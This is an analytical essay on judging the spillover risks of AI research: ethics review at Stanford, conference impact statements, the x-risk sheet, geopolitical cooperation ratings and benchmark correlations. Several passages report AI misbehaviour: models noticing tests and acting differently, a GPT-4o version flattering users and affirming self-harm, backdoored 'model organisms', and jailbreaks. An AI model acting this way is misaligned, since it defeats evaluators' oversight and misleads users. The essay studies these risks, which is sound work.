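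Interviews with 16 researchers help clarify what "influenced" meant. Four could name a concrete change. One engineer's team, for example, was considering making privacy its main research question, with well-being in buildings as one application. Six others expected the review to affect projects that had barely started, and five saw no effect. The remaining researcher said the comments might have changed the design if they hadn't concerned data the team had already collected.

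The study had no comparison group, and nobody had asked the researchers about their plans or attitudes beforehand. Someone who would have added a privacy safeguard anyway could sincerely credit the panel for it. A few participants had chosen this grant programme because of the ethics review and were probably more receptive than most. The survey also left out the large grants, and 12 seed projects did not respond. If the review had influenced none of those 12, the share of projects influenced would fall from 58 to about 38 percent. Bernstein and colleagues evaluated a process they had designed, though they brought in outside researchers for the interviews.

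The panel's written comments are stronger evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory or goodwill. On 26 of the 35 seed projects, the panel raised a concern that the applicants had not mentioned. This count doesn't show whether the concerns were important or whether acting on them prevented harm.

HAI could test fairly cheaply how the panel's comments affect research design. It could ask every team to revise its plan after two weeks, giving the comments to a randomly chosen half of the teams before they revise and to the other half only afterwards. Readers who didn't know which teams had seen the comments could then compare the revised plans.

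### Later use at Stanford and elsewhere

In a letter to the National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Bias came up in 80 percent of the projects and deliberate misuse in 61 percent. These percentages don't show how serious the risks were or whether anyone changed a project because of them.

One case in the letter resembles the spillovers that worry biologists. A team planned software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised from the examples in the application form that someone could use it to find poisons. The team offered to publicise the proper uses and monitor what users did, but the panel encouraged stronger measures. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel, which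 began developing a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

The process was still in use in August 2026, when applications closed for Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, about 25 awards of up to $75,000. There is little evidence that other institutions have adopted it. A Stanford University brochure, *Embedding Ethics in Learning and Innovation* (2023), claims that several unnamed major technology companies were using the review as a model and that the European Commission's ethics service wanted to learn from it. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) mentions Northeastern, Pittsburgh and Utah as universities where researchers can consult experts, a looser arrangement than Stanford's.

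Parts of the idea are older than Stanford's version. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists ethics bodies that Microsoft Research and Google DeepMind set up in 2013 and 2019, and Bernstein and colleagues say Microsoft's programme inspired them. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme also reviewed ethics after scientific evaluation and before funding. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how applicants filled in a checklist and at least two independent experts then examined each proposal sent to screening.

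In the United States, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 calls on the National Science Foundation to include ethical, social, safety and security considerations in its merit review, according to AERA (2024), an association of education researchers. Stanford HAI advised the foundation to extend its existing question about benefits to society to cover possible harms. It thought adding one or two reviewers to existing panels might take less time than creating a separate process. A faculty panel that can handle 40 proposals can't handle 4,000. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that staff could screen out about half of the proposals as low risk before faculty read them.

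### Impact statements at conferences

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring authors to include a statement on the ethical aspects and future societal consequences of their work, both good and bad. The requirement wasn't tied to a grant, and the statement didn't count towards the page limit. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021), the official guidance was limited.

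Nanayakkara and her co-authors analysed 300 of the statements for how specific they were, how certain the authors sounded and whether the consequences described were good or bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) covers all 1,898. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) summarises this and related research as showing that authors varied in how much they discussed harms and limitations. Such variation is unsurprising when authors have little guidance and want their papers accepted.

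NeurIPS later replaced the statement with a checklist. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable to whether their paper discusses positive and negative societal impacts, and give a short justification. *HELICS*, a paper on generating synthetic human genomes, answered yes and listed misuse of the genomes among the risks it discussed. The answer shows that the paper discusses misuse, but doesn't indicate how likely misuse is. The conference also introduced ethics guidelines in 2021, and that year it accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds.

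Reviewers at another major conference, ICLR, can flag a paper for ethical concerns. Nishi and colleagues compared 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn with the versions their authors later resubmitted or posted elsewhere. In 217 cases they found no change related to the concern, and in 153 the authors had mainly changed the wording. Only 76 papers, or 17 percent, had different methods or procedures. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. The study misses researchers who abandoned a project because of a flag, so it may understate the effect of flagging.

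This 17 percent and Stanford's 58 percent measure different things. Nishi and colleagues looked for changes in the papers, whereas researchers could say in the Stanford survey that the review had influenced them without identifying any change. The four of 16 Stanford interviewees (25 percent) who named a concrete change are a closer comparison, but with so few people the difference from 17 percent means little.

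There are still good reasons to expect more from a review before funding. A team that hasn't collected its data can change whom it recruits or what it records, while a team with a finished paper would have to repeat the work. A Stanford applicant is also questioned by someone assigned to look for missing risks, and has to satisfy that person to be sure of the money. In the 25 ICLR cases that Nishi and colleagues read closely, usually only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, and the others discussed technical matters.

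HAI loses much of this leverage once it has paid. Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask for yearly updates on the commitments, which would help. The 2026 call requires a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but doesn't mention the commitments made to the panel. Without a check, a research team could drop its commitments as easily as the ICLR authors did.

### Whether the concern score could rank proposals

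The panel's 1-to-5 rating is a spillover score in the broad sense, but a poor measure of expected harm. Panelists express concern about everything from surveillance to unrepresentative data, and a 4 doesn't correspond to a set probability or amount of damage. One project might get a 4 because it will almost certainly treat some users slightly unfairly, and another because it has a remote chance of causing mass poisoning.

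The statement does not supply the missing probabilities either. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began requiring a plan to reduce it. This was sensible, since applicants have an interest in calling their risks small, but it moved the discussion away from likelihood. One team developing models to interpret satellite-style imagery argued that authoritarian states could already gather such data, so its project would add little to mass surveillance. This is an argument about the counterfactual share. The panel doubted the team's assumption and suggested collecting evidence on current surveillance, but it passed the proposal without requiring that evidence, which would have been needed to estimate the spillover risk.

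One applicant, a medical researcher, told the interviewers that the hard part was working out how important a concern was, and that the review hadn't helped to weigh the good uses against the bad. Another, an engineer, couldn't tell how serious the panel thought the issue was. The panel had a number that roughly measured this but didn't share it with applicants.

Ranking proposals by that number would be difficult even if everyone agreed on its meaning. Two readers using a five-point scale can produce only nine different averages, so at least four of 35 proposals must have the same average. Different pairs of readers also rate different proposals, and some readers are stricter than others. At least one panel member wanted to veto several projects, yet the panel eventually supported all of them. Bernstein and colleagues suspected that different readers would express similar levels of concern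 about the same proposal, but they hadn't tested this properly. HAI could have every panel member rate the same few proposals to see who is stricter. It could also ask for separate ratings of how bad a harm would be and how likely it is.

The panel sees only proposals that HAI already wants to fund, so even a better score couldn't help HAI choose between proposals just above and just below the cutoff, which is where Sandbrink's tiebreaker would apply. For that, HAI would also have to send the panel some proposals from just below the cutoff. The Stanford Daily had reported that the review was not meant to determine whether a proposal gets funded, but the later 2026 call lists the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria, without stating their weight.

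Using the score to rank could also make the statements less honest. One engineer in the interviews worried that reviewers might someday combine scientific merit and societal good into a weighted score, which would be close to deducting points for risk. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) points out that funders' criteria already give applicants little reason to mention negative impacts. Under the present system, a team that admits to a serious risk can expect questions and perhaps a few more pages to write. If the team could lose the grant by admitting the risk, it would do better to leave the risk out and hope that neither reader thought of it.

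## Rating AI safety research by expert judgement

Stanford's panel used one rating for every kind of concern. People who assess AI safety research worry about a more specific spillover, the capabilities externality, in which safety work also raises general capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) explains how researchers can recognise and limit this spillover, and it counts reasoning, making a series of decisions, and answering accurately on typical tasks among the general capabilities. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential.)

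They think extra capability can make AI safer or more dangerous. A more intelligent system may avoid mistakes and help people decide wisely, but it can also do more damage if it goes wrong or if someone directs it to cause harm. They expect that an intelligent AI, like an intelligent person, won't necessarily be honest or kind. A researcher who improves both safety and capability therefore can't be sure of having reduced the total risk.

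### Models A, B and C

Hendrycks and Mazeika imagine a researcher who wants a model that is safer than model A on some measure. Models B and C are both safer on that measure, but only C is more capable than A.

Suppose A scores 50 for safety and 50 for capability, B scores 60 and 50, and C scores 60 and 60. B and C have the same safety score, but if models usually gain a point of safety with each point of capability, C's extra safety would have arrived anyway as models improved. Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer B because they want safety research to achieve more than this default.

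They call this improving the safety-capabilities balance or, more loosely, the safety-capabilities ratio. With these scores the ratio is 1.2 for B and 1 for A and C. A funder shouldn't take the ratio literally, because the two scales are arbitrary. If every model scored 50 points higher on the capability test, the ratios would be 0.5 for A, 0.6 for B and about 0.55 for C. C would then seem to improve on A's balance although neither model had changed.

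They advise researchers to measure a method's effect on both a safety goal and an indicator of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. They advise more cautious researchers to avoid raising general capability at all. This is sometimes feasible even where safety and capability tend to rise together. For example, more accurate image models are usually better at anomaly detection (noticing inputs unlike their training data), but some methods improve detection without making the model much more accurate.

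The advice can also change what a project studies. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, honesty and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Accuracy is a general capability, so they suggest working on the other two. They are also wary of training models on users' preferences about tasks such as summarising or writing code, because users prefer smarter models. They would rather see research on lasting human values, such as knowledge and friendship.

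### The x-risk sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the x-risk sheet, a 15-item questionnaire, to help researchers judge their own work. Seven items require a written answer and eight are boxes to tick. The first eight items cover how the research could lower existential risk, including which dangers it addresses, whether the findings depend on strong assumptions, and whether the method depends on people being reliable.

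Six questions then deal with the safety-capabilities balance. The researcher has to explain how the work improves safety more than capability, and describe one way it could hasten general capabilities or existential risks. The four boxes in this part ask whether:

- the work advances tasks that usually belong to capabilities research
- it helps with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning or planning
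- the skill it studies is closely tied to general cognitive ability or education in humans
- it improves safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities.

The last question leaves room for uncertainties.

The sheet doesn't produce a total, and no individual answer is decisive, according to its instructions. Counting the ticks would be a poor substitute for a total. The box for general goals lists nearly twenty of them, including helpfulness and data compression, so a strict reader could tick it for much of the useful research in AI. The same property of a method can also count in its favor in one half of the sheet and against it in the other. For example, adversarial training, which makes a model robust by training it on inputs designed to fool it, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and costs more. These drawbacks are reassuring about capabilities externalities, but they also lead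 Hendrycks and Mazeika to tick the box for competitive pressures, since companies may not want to use a method that makes their products worse.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the sheet for five papers, and one of their answers shows how much depends on who does the rating. The paper introduced 25 text-based adventure games that test whether an AI agent behaves morally. To run the experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers modified a widely used software library so that it generated text faster. On the sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledged that this contributes to capabilities research but left the box for general goals empty, arguing that other tools already offered similar speedups. That is a reasonable argument about the counterfactual share, but they co-authored this paper and at least one other in the set, and an outsider might well have ticked the box.

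They also rate twelve research problems from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability. AI for cyberdefence, for instance, gets two for importance and three for each of the others. The ratings don't cover capabilities externalities, so a funder who used them to choose between fields would miss the spillover they warn about in the rest of the paper. This spillover is clear in cyberdefence, where a tool that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

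### Problems that appear only in strong models

Some researchers object that certain safety problems can be studied only in models that reason or plan well, so safety researchers have to advance those abilities themselves. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of other important problems remain to work on. Many people are already improving general capabilities, and safety researchers can wait for the results and use them.

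The premise of this objection has become much easier to defend since 2022. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe systems that recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Their report is the second edition of the Singapore Consensus, a list of safety research priorities that scientists, companies and government institutes drew up at a conference. In one case they cite, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was in a test, and concluded that its evaluations couldn't provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Researchers could hardly have observed this problem in a model too weak to notice a test.

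Even so, the advice to rely on other people's progress has held up well. Safety researchers didn't need to build the stronger models, because commercial developers did. Anyone can now download and study capable open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best of these are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models.

Researchers can also study a problem before it appears naturally. In the first edition of *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) recommend work on "model organisms", simplified AI systems with a deliberate fault. A team might train a model to behave harmfully only after a particular trigger, then test whether a safety method detects it. This supports the argument that useful work is possible without advancing capabilities. However, a planted fault may differ from one that develops by itself, as Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge in their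 own sheet for a paper on hidden triggers.

If researchers must wait for companies to build dangerous models before they can study the danger properly, protection arrives late. Differential technological development aims for the opposite. Bengio and colleagues report that models' awareness of testing has already undermined some evaluations, and the remedies they list, such as removing the cues that reveal a test, still need research. A safety team at a leading company might have started that research earlier by building a stronger model itself, but doing so would also have created the danger sooner.

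Hendrycks and Mazeika observed that capabilities research is not neglected. This is even more true now, since Bengio and colleagues expect this year's AI investment to exceed the economic output of a top-30 country. But their observation also weakens the case for strictly avoiding capabilities externalities. If thousands of engineers are about to find an improvement anyway, a safety team that finds it slightly earlier adds little harm. A funder can therefore accept a small externality in return for a large gain in safety, while still refusing projects whose main purpose is to build a stronger model to study.

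Hendrycks and Mazeika answer two further objections. The first is a company's claim that it has the best motives and must therefore build powerful AI before its competitors. They doubt that such a company could keep a large lead, and the small gap between closed and open models supports their view. The second is that safety work will create false confidence and lead companies to release models sooner. In 2022 they replied that many companies had no credible safety effort, so false confidence was mainly a concern for the future. It has since become a current concern, as Bengio and colleagues describe a case from April 2025 in which OpenAI reportedly failed to detect in its evaluations that a version of GPT-4o flattered users excessively, even affirming self-harm in some cases.

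### Safety through better performance

The US National Science Foundation applied a related test to grant proposals. In the solicitation for its 2023 programme on safe learning-enabled systems, it excluded projects whose safety gains come "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy on standard tasks.

Reviewers can apply this eligibility rule without estimating any harm, because they only have to read how the applicants expect to make the system safer. A team that wants to prevent car accidents by training a more accurate image recogniser would be out of scope. A team that programs the car to slow down when its image recognition is uncertain would probably be in scope, because the safety gain doesn't depend on a higher score on standard tests.

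However, the wording is narrower than a ban on capabilities externalities, because it covers only the source of the safety gains, not the project's other effects. The rule excludes the project if the researcher made Model C safer by raising its capability, but allows it if the researcher worked directly on safety and capability rose as a side effect, even a large one.

A tool for seeing how a model works internally could pass in this way, although engineers might use it mainly to improve performance. Research that gives a model a better understanding of its own situation could also pass. Applicants could argue that such a model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, and its standard accuracy scores might not change, but it might also become better at recognising tests. The word "primarily" allows further leeway, since a project could still get a substantial minority of its safety gain from better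 performance. And if scores on a supposed safety measure rise with general capability, applicants who work on improving them can truthfully say that they aren't pursuing a standard performance metric.

The rule can also exclude harmless work. Suppose a team wants to prevent factory accidents by making a small program more accurate at spotting worn pump valves. The whole safety gain comes from accuracy, so the proposal may be out of scope, yet it would barely advance general AI capabilities. The foundation's wording is better at keeping safety money out of ordinary performance research than at limiting spillover risk.

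A funder could close part of the gap by borrowing from Hendrycks and Mazeika and asking applicants to describe one way their work might speed up general capabilities and, where possible, to report the method's effect on a standard capability test. Reviewers would then look more closely at projects with a large effect. Purely theoretical proposals have nothing to test yet, so reviewers would have to rely on judgement for those.

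### When the recipient is a rival state

All of these assessments count a capability gain the same whoever obtains it, but a government deciding whether to work with a rival cares who gains. The Oxford-led paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) rates four areas of safety research on four risks of such cooperation. Its main case is the United States and China.

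Such cooperation has precedents. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the electronic locks on American nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries wanted to avoid accidental escalation, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapon secrets. Few technologies can be shared this easily without revealing related secrets.

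The first of their four risks is that joint research advances AI capabilities worldwide. Cooperation could also help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The areas they rate are:

- verification, meaning ways to check claims about AI systems or resources, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model
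- protocols, which are written procedures and best practices
- infrastructure, such as shared computers and software for safety research
- evaluations, the methods for testing what a system can do and how safe it is.

| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Advances a rival's capabilities | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
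| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are rated easiest because writing down shared practice mostly uses knowledge everyone already has and requires no access to anyone else's AI system. The remaining danger is political, since states and companies sometimes shape international standards to suit themselves.

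Verification gets low risk ratings for a similar reason. It is meant to confirm a claim, and the parties can agree beforehand which facts to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory using certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The ratings for the last two risks are slightly higher because an inspector in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a partner might build a secret way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying people who find flaws.

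Infrastructure is harder to rate because it has many uses. A shared computing cluster can run safety experiments or train a dangerous model, and building it may require a country to reveal details of its existing systems. However, partners may notice if someone misuses a cluster they all share.

Evaluations can be risky because testers try to find the most a model can do. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved models' results on many tasks and later became part of some products. Such a technique helps testers find dangerous abilities, but it also helps developers build better models. Tests for biological or cyber weapons can also pass on specialist knowledge. Testing whether a model gives biased answers carries much less risk, so the overall rating for evaluations hides large differences between projects.

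The ratings are expert judgements without units. Bucknall and colleagues don't define the boundary between "minimal" and "moderate", and they assess only the risks of cooperation, leaving its benefits for later work. They don't advise against cooperating on infrastructure or evaluations. A government can use the ratings to choose which area to try first, but not to decide whether a particular project is worth its risk.

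### A score for each recipient

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between the first two risks. Suppose the leading country's best model has a capability of 100 and its rival's has 90. A joint safety project gives the rival a technique worth 5 points that the leader already uses. The worldwide frontier stays at 100, but the leader's advantage shrinks from 10 to 5. If the technique is instead new to both countries, the frontier rises to 105 and the advantage stays at 10. A government that wants to stay ahead would worry about the first project, while someone who thinks the frontier is moving too fast would worry about the second.

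In the published table, however, these two risks have identical ratings in every row. The written explanations distinguish between them, but a scale of three grades is too coarse to show the difference.

A spillover score needs to state who is expected to receive the spillover. A test for biological weapons knowledge might carry little risk if two allied government institutes share it, more if a rival takes part, and still more if the team publishes everything, including the methods for drawing out dangerous answers. If a funder requires open publication, the score should consider anyone who can use the results. A funder that allows restricted release could ask for a separate score for each arrangement, and might find that changing the publication plan lowers the risk more than choosing a different project.

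Existing checks on academic cooperation consider the recipient. Researchers may have to look up a partner on sanctions lists or ask about military links. Bucknall and colleagues find that few of these checks consider the particular technology. Their own ratings do, but they treat the rival as a general type and take little account of which rival it is or what it already knows.

### Areas of mutual interest

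The Singapore Consensus reports aim to identify research that competitors can share safely. Both use the phrase "areas of mutual interest" and compare AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange safety information. In the 2025 edition, Song and colleagues defined these areas as research results and other information that developers would themselves benefit from sharing widely. A year later, Bengio and colleagues defined them as areas where developers "have minimal downside risks in collaborating".

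The 2026 definition is closer to a spillover score than the 2025 one because it concerns the risk of sharing. The two definitions can favor different projects. A developer may run almost no risk by sharing a set of technical terms, yet gain nothing from it, and such a project fits the 2026 definition better. Joint tests for biological weapons knowledge might benefit both countries involved but carry considerable risk, so they fit the 2025 definition better.

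Both editions give verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as examples, and cite Bucknall and colleagues. Bucknall and colleagues only partly support this list, since they found evaluations harder to share than verification or protocols. In the 2025 edition, Song and colleagues thought a company or country might want to warn others that a new system could help criminals, but noted that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share. In the corresponding passage of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call better evaluation of dangerous capabilities a shared global interest without repeating this caution, although elsewhere they make an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

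Agreement between these documents is also weaker evidence than it might appear, because Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann helped write both editions and co-wrote the paper with the ratings. More than 100 people took part in each conference, so the result is more than the opinion of a small group, but a text that everyone must accept tends to leave out examples they disagree about.

The second edition keeps the first's leading example, thresholds for unacceptable risk. Bengio and colleagues also identify two other areas. One is filters that remove harmful material, such as instructions for biological weapons, from a model's training data. They argue that filters are easy to share and that no developer benefits from having such material. In one study they cite, filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to later training on biological hazards as other safety methods did. Their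 argument for sharing filters among developers is convincing, but releasing them more widely needs more care, because someone with bad intentions could use a good filter to find the material it is meant to remove.

The other new area is managing the risks of open-weight models. Once a developer has released the weights, people anywhere can download and modify the model, and nobody can recall it. Every country is exposed to the same misuse, whoever built the model, which is a strong reason to share protective methods. The usual worry about helping a rival get the model no longer applies, because the rival already has it.

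The Singapore reports also treat some capability gains as benefits. Bengio and colleagues write that unreliable and insecure AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) are holding back adoption, and they recommend research on agents partly because it would enable innovation. On Hendrycks and Mazeika's sheet, a project that made agents better at planning would get a tick in the box for general goals. Bucknall and colleagues list making a system more suitable for deployment among the ways safety research can advance capabilities. A funder who asks experts to rate a project on agent reliability should therefore ask whether they counted faster adoption as a benefit or a harm. Otherwise two people who expect the same effects could give the project opposite scores.

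## Measuring the overlap of safety and capability with benchmarks

Measurement could settle some disagreements between expert raters. Benchmarks are standard tests with fixed scoring rules for comparing AI models, and researchers present some of them as measures of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely scores on these safety benchmarks follow general capability. Most of the team, which included Hendrycks and Mazeika, worked at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit.

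### From test scores to a capability correlation

The method has four steps.

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each capability test. The main analysis covered 26 chat models (models with extra training in conversation and following instructions) and 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A test with widely spread scores then counts no more than one with tightly bunched scores.
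3. Find the first principal component. This is the set of weights, one per test, that spreads the models' weighted totals as widely as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Each model's weighted total is its capability score.
4. Give the same models a safety test, reverse the scale if necessary so that higher means safer, and calculate the rank correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores.

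The capability scores ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, with an average of zero. The score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the 12 tests.

Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the models. For *n* models it is 1 − 6*D* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *D* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Suppose five models have capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and safety ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The ranks differ by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so *D* is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Ren and colleagues would write this as 80 percent. The correlation ranges from −100 percent for opposite orders to 100 percent for identical orders.

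Ranks don't reflect the size of the differences. If the five safety scores all lay between 70.1 and 70.5, the correlation would still be 80 percent, even though a far more capable model would be hardly any safer. A reader made a similar point in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's post about the paper. A co-author agreed that a high correlation is less concerning when scores barely vary, because a real safety method would then stand out.

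Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 40 percent low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5 percent between the mathematics sections of two US college entrance exams. Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent.

### Results for the models of 2024

| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations in everyday situations | 82.2% |
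| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Rejecting common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round a model's refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |
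| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Correlations with the computing power used in training were similar, for example 81.6 percent for ETHICS.

ETHICS tests whether a model recognises what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it behaves. Ren and colleagues suggest that knowledge improves with capability and behaviour may not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring how much each new test overlaps with capability. The WMDP result follows almost directly from the test's design, since a model that knows less biology scores as safer. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a similar example, in which people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design weapons.

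Tests at the top of the table are easy to use for safetywashing, which means presenting an improvement in general AI capability as progress in safety. A company could train a larger model and advertise it as more truthful because its TruthfulQA score rose. Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind reported one part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety result for its Gemma models. The questions in that part can be answered from the accompanying passage, so they mostly measure reading comprehension. Scores on them had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability. BBQ's creators had included them only for comparison with the test's ambiguous questions.

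Safetywashing can be unintentional. Ren and colleagues think people often count work as safety research because a well-known safety team did it. They also mention companies that want to look responsible and researchers who want to appeal to funders.

### Two measures of calibration

The choice of metric can decide whether a safety property seems to overlap with capability. Ren and colleagues measured chat models' calibration on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and correlated it with accuracy on the same test instead of with the capability score. The correlation was 20.1 percent when they measured calibration by root-mean-square calibration error and 95.5 percent when they used the Brier score.

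Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right at that level of confidence. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. The Brier score equals the square of the calibration error plus the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of right answers at each level of confidence. This second term is small when a model gets nearly everything right.

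Three imaginary models show the effect. Each gives the same confidence for every answer.

| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |
| C | 100% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B has a much better Brier score because it is more accurate. C is overconfident but still scores better than A. The Brier score therefore mostly tracks accuracy when models differ widely in ability. It can still be a fair way to compare calibration methods on a single model whose accuracy hardly changes.

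The 20.1 percent figure is rather unstable. The same error measure had a correlation of 47.9 percent on a test of physical common sense, which is above the team's limit for a low correlation. On MMLU, the correlation fell to −8.2 percent after a standard adjustment to the models' confidence.

### What a funder can learn from the correlation

The correlation describes a benchmark across a set of models, but a funder has to judge a project. Suppose a team seeks funding to make chatbots more truthful and plans to measure success with TruthfulQA. The benchmark's 81.2 percent correlation with capability suggests that later models would score higher even without the project, so the funder should credit the project with less benefit. But the correlation doesn't show that the project would raise capability. The team might build a filter that catches popular myths, which would improve the score without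 changing the model's mathematical ability.

Successful safety research can even produce a high correlation. If developers adopted a training method that made larger models harder to trick, resistance to tricks would start to rise with capability. Ren and colleagues would welcome this, because safety researchers could then move on to problems that ordinary progress doesn't solve.

A low correlation with capabilities also doesn't show that research is useful or harmless. A test that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation near zero. Resistance to jailbreaks has a low correlation too, but a paper that publishes a new jailbreak may help people misuse models.

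Ren and colleagues probably dismiss some research too quickly because of the test it uses. They classify GPQA as a test of scalable oversight, which is the supervision of AI systems on tasks their supervisors do not fully understand. A model's own GPQA score measures capability, but the test's creators intended the questions for experiments on whether people can get truthful information from a system that knows more than they do. A researcher could keep the model fixed and compare how often people reach the right answer with and without a new method of supervision. The 77.7 percent correlation has no bearing on that result.

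The choice of models also affects the correlation. A commenter on the team's post pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, which could produce a correlation by itself. Someone could also lower the figure by choosing more models with safety training. A co-author accepted in reply that the correlations aren't causal and may not persist, but considered them a practical starting point for researchers and funders who want to know which problems will remain as models grow.

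Eight of the 26 chat models belonged to one family, Qwen 1.5. Even if all 26 were independent, a correlation of 40 percent would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0 to 70 percent, so a funder shouldn't treat 40 percent as a sharp boundary.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a small sample can be in tests of AI agents. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −64 percent, but among 18 models the correlation was 2 percent. The choice of metric also mattered. On a test in which models judge records of agents' actions, the correlation with MMLU was 71 percent for overall accuracy (averaged over safe and unsafe records) but 16 percent for recognising the safe ones.

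### Evidence from newer models

The main 2024 analysis covered only open-weight models, and GPT-4o was already clearly ahead of them. The closest thing to a replication, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), covers newer and larger models. The team ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety tests. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to rankings on capability tests than to one another. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024. The team also found that BBQ accuracy scores fit better with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, and that they are often the only bias results reported in recent commercial releases.

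Part of the overlap may come from the tests' format. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. This might help explain the 2024 figures, since TruthfulQA's correlation fell from 81.2 to 32.8 percent when models wrote their own answers and a judge rated only whether those answers were true. But a model can score well on that measure by declining to comment. When the score also rewarded informative answers, the correlation was 72.9 percent, so format is at most part of the explanation.

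The 2024 result for sycophancy may already be out of date. In their post, Ren's team thought it reasonable to expect that sycophancy would eventually decrease with capability, just as TruthfulQA scores had come to improve with it. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) offers modest support for this. In Google's Gemini 2.5 generation, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model (1.94 against 1.71 on the study's scale), but in generation 3.0 it was slightly less so (1.46 against 1.53). These differences are small, come from one model family, and could reflect training changes unrelated to size.

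Other safety properties still don't follow capability. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about applying human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews research on model size and concludes that whether larger models are safer depends on the risk and often on the method. In one family of image-reading models it cites, a form of sycophancy rose from 72.4 to 95.3 percent between the small and large versions, while a different fault almost disappeared.

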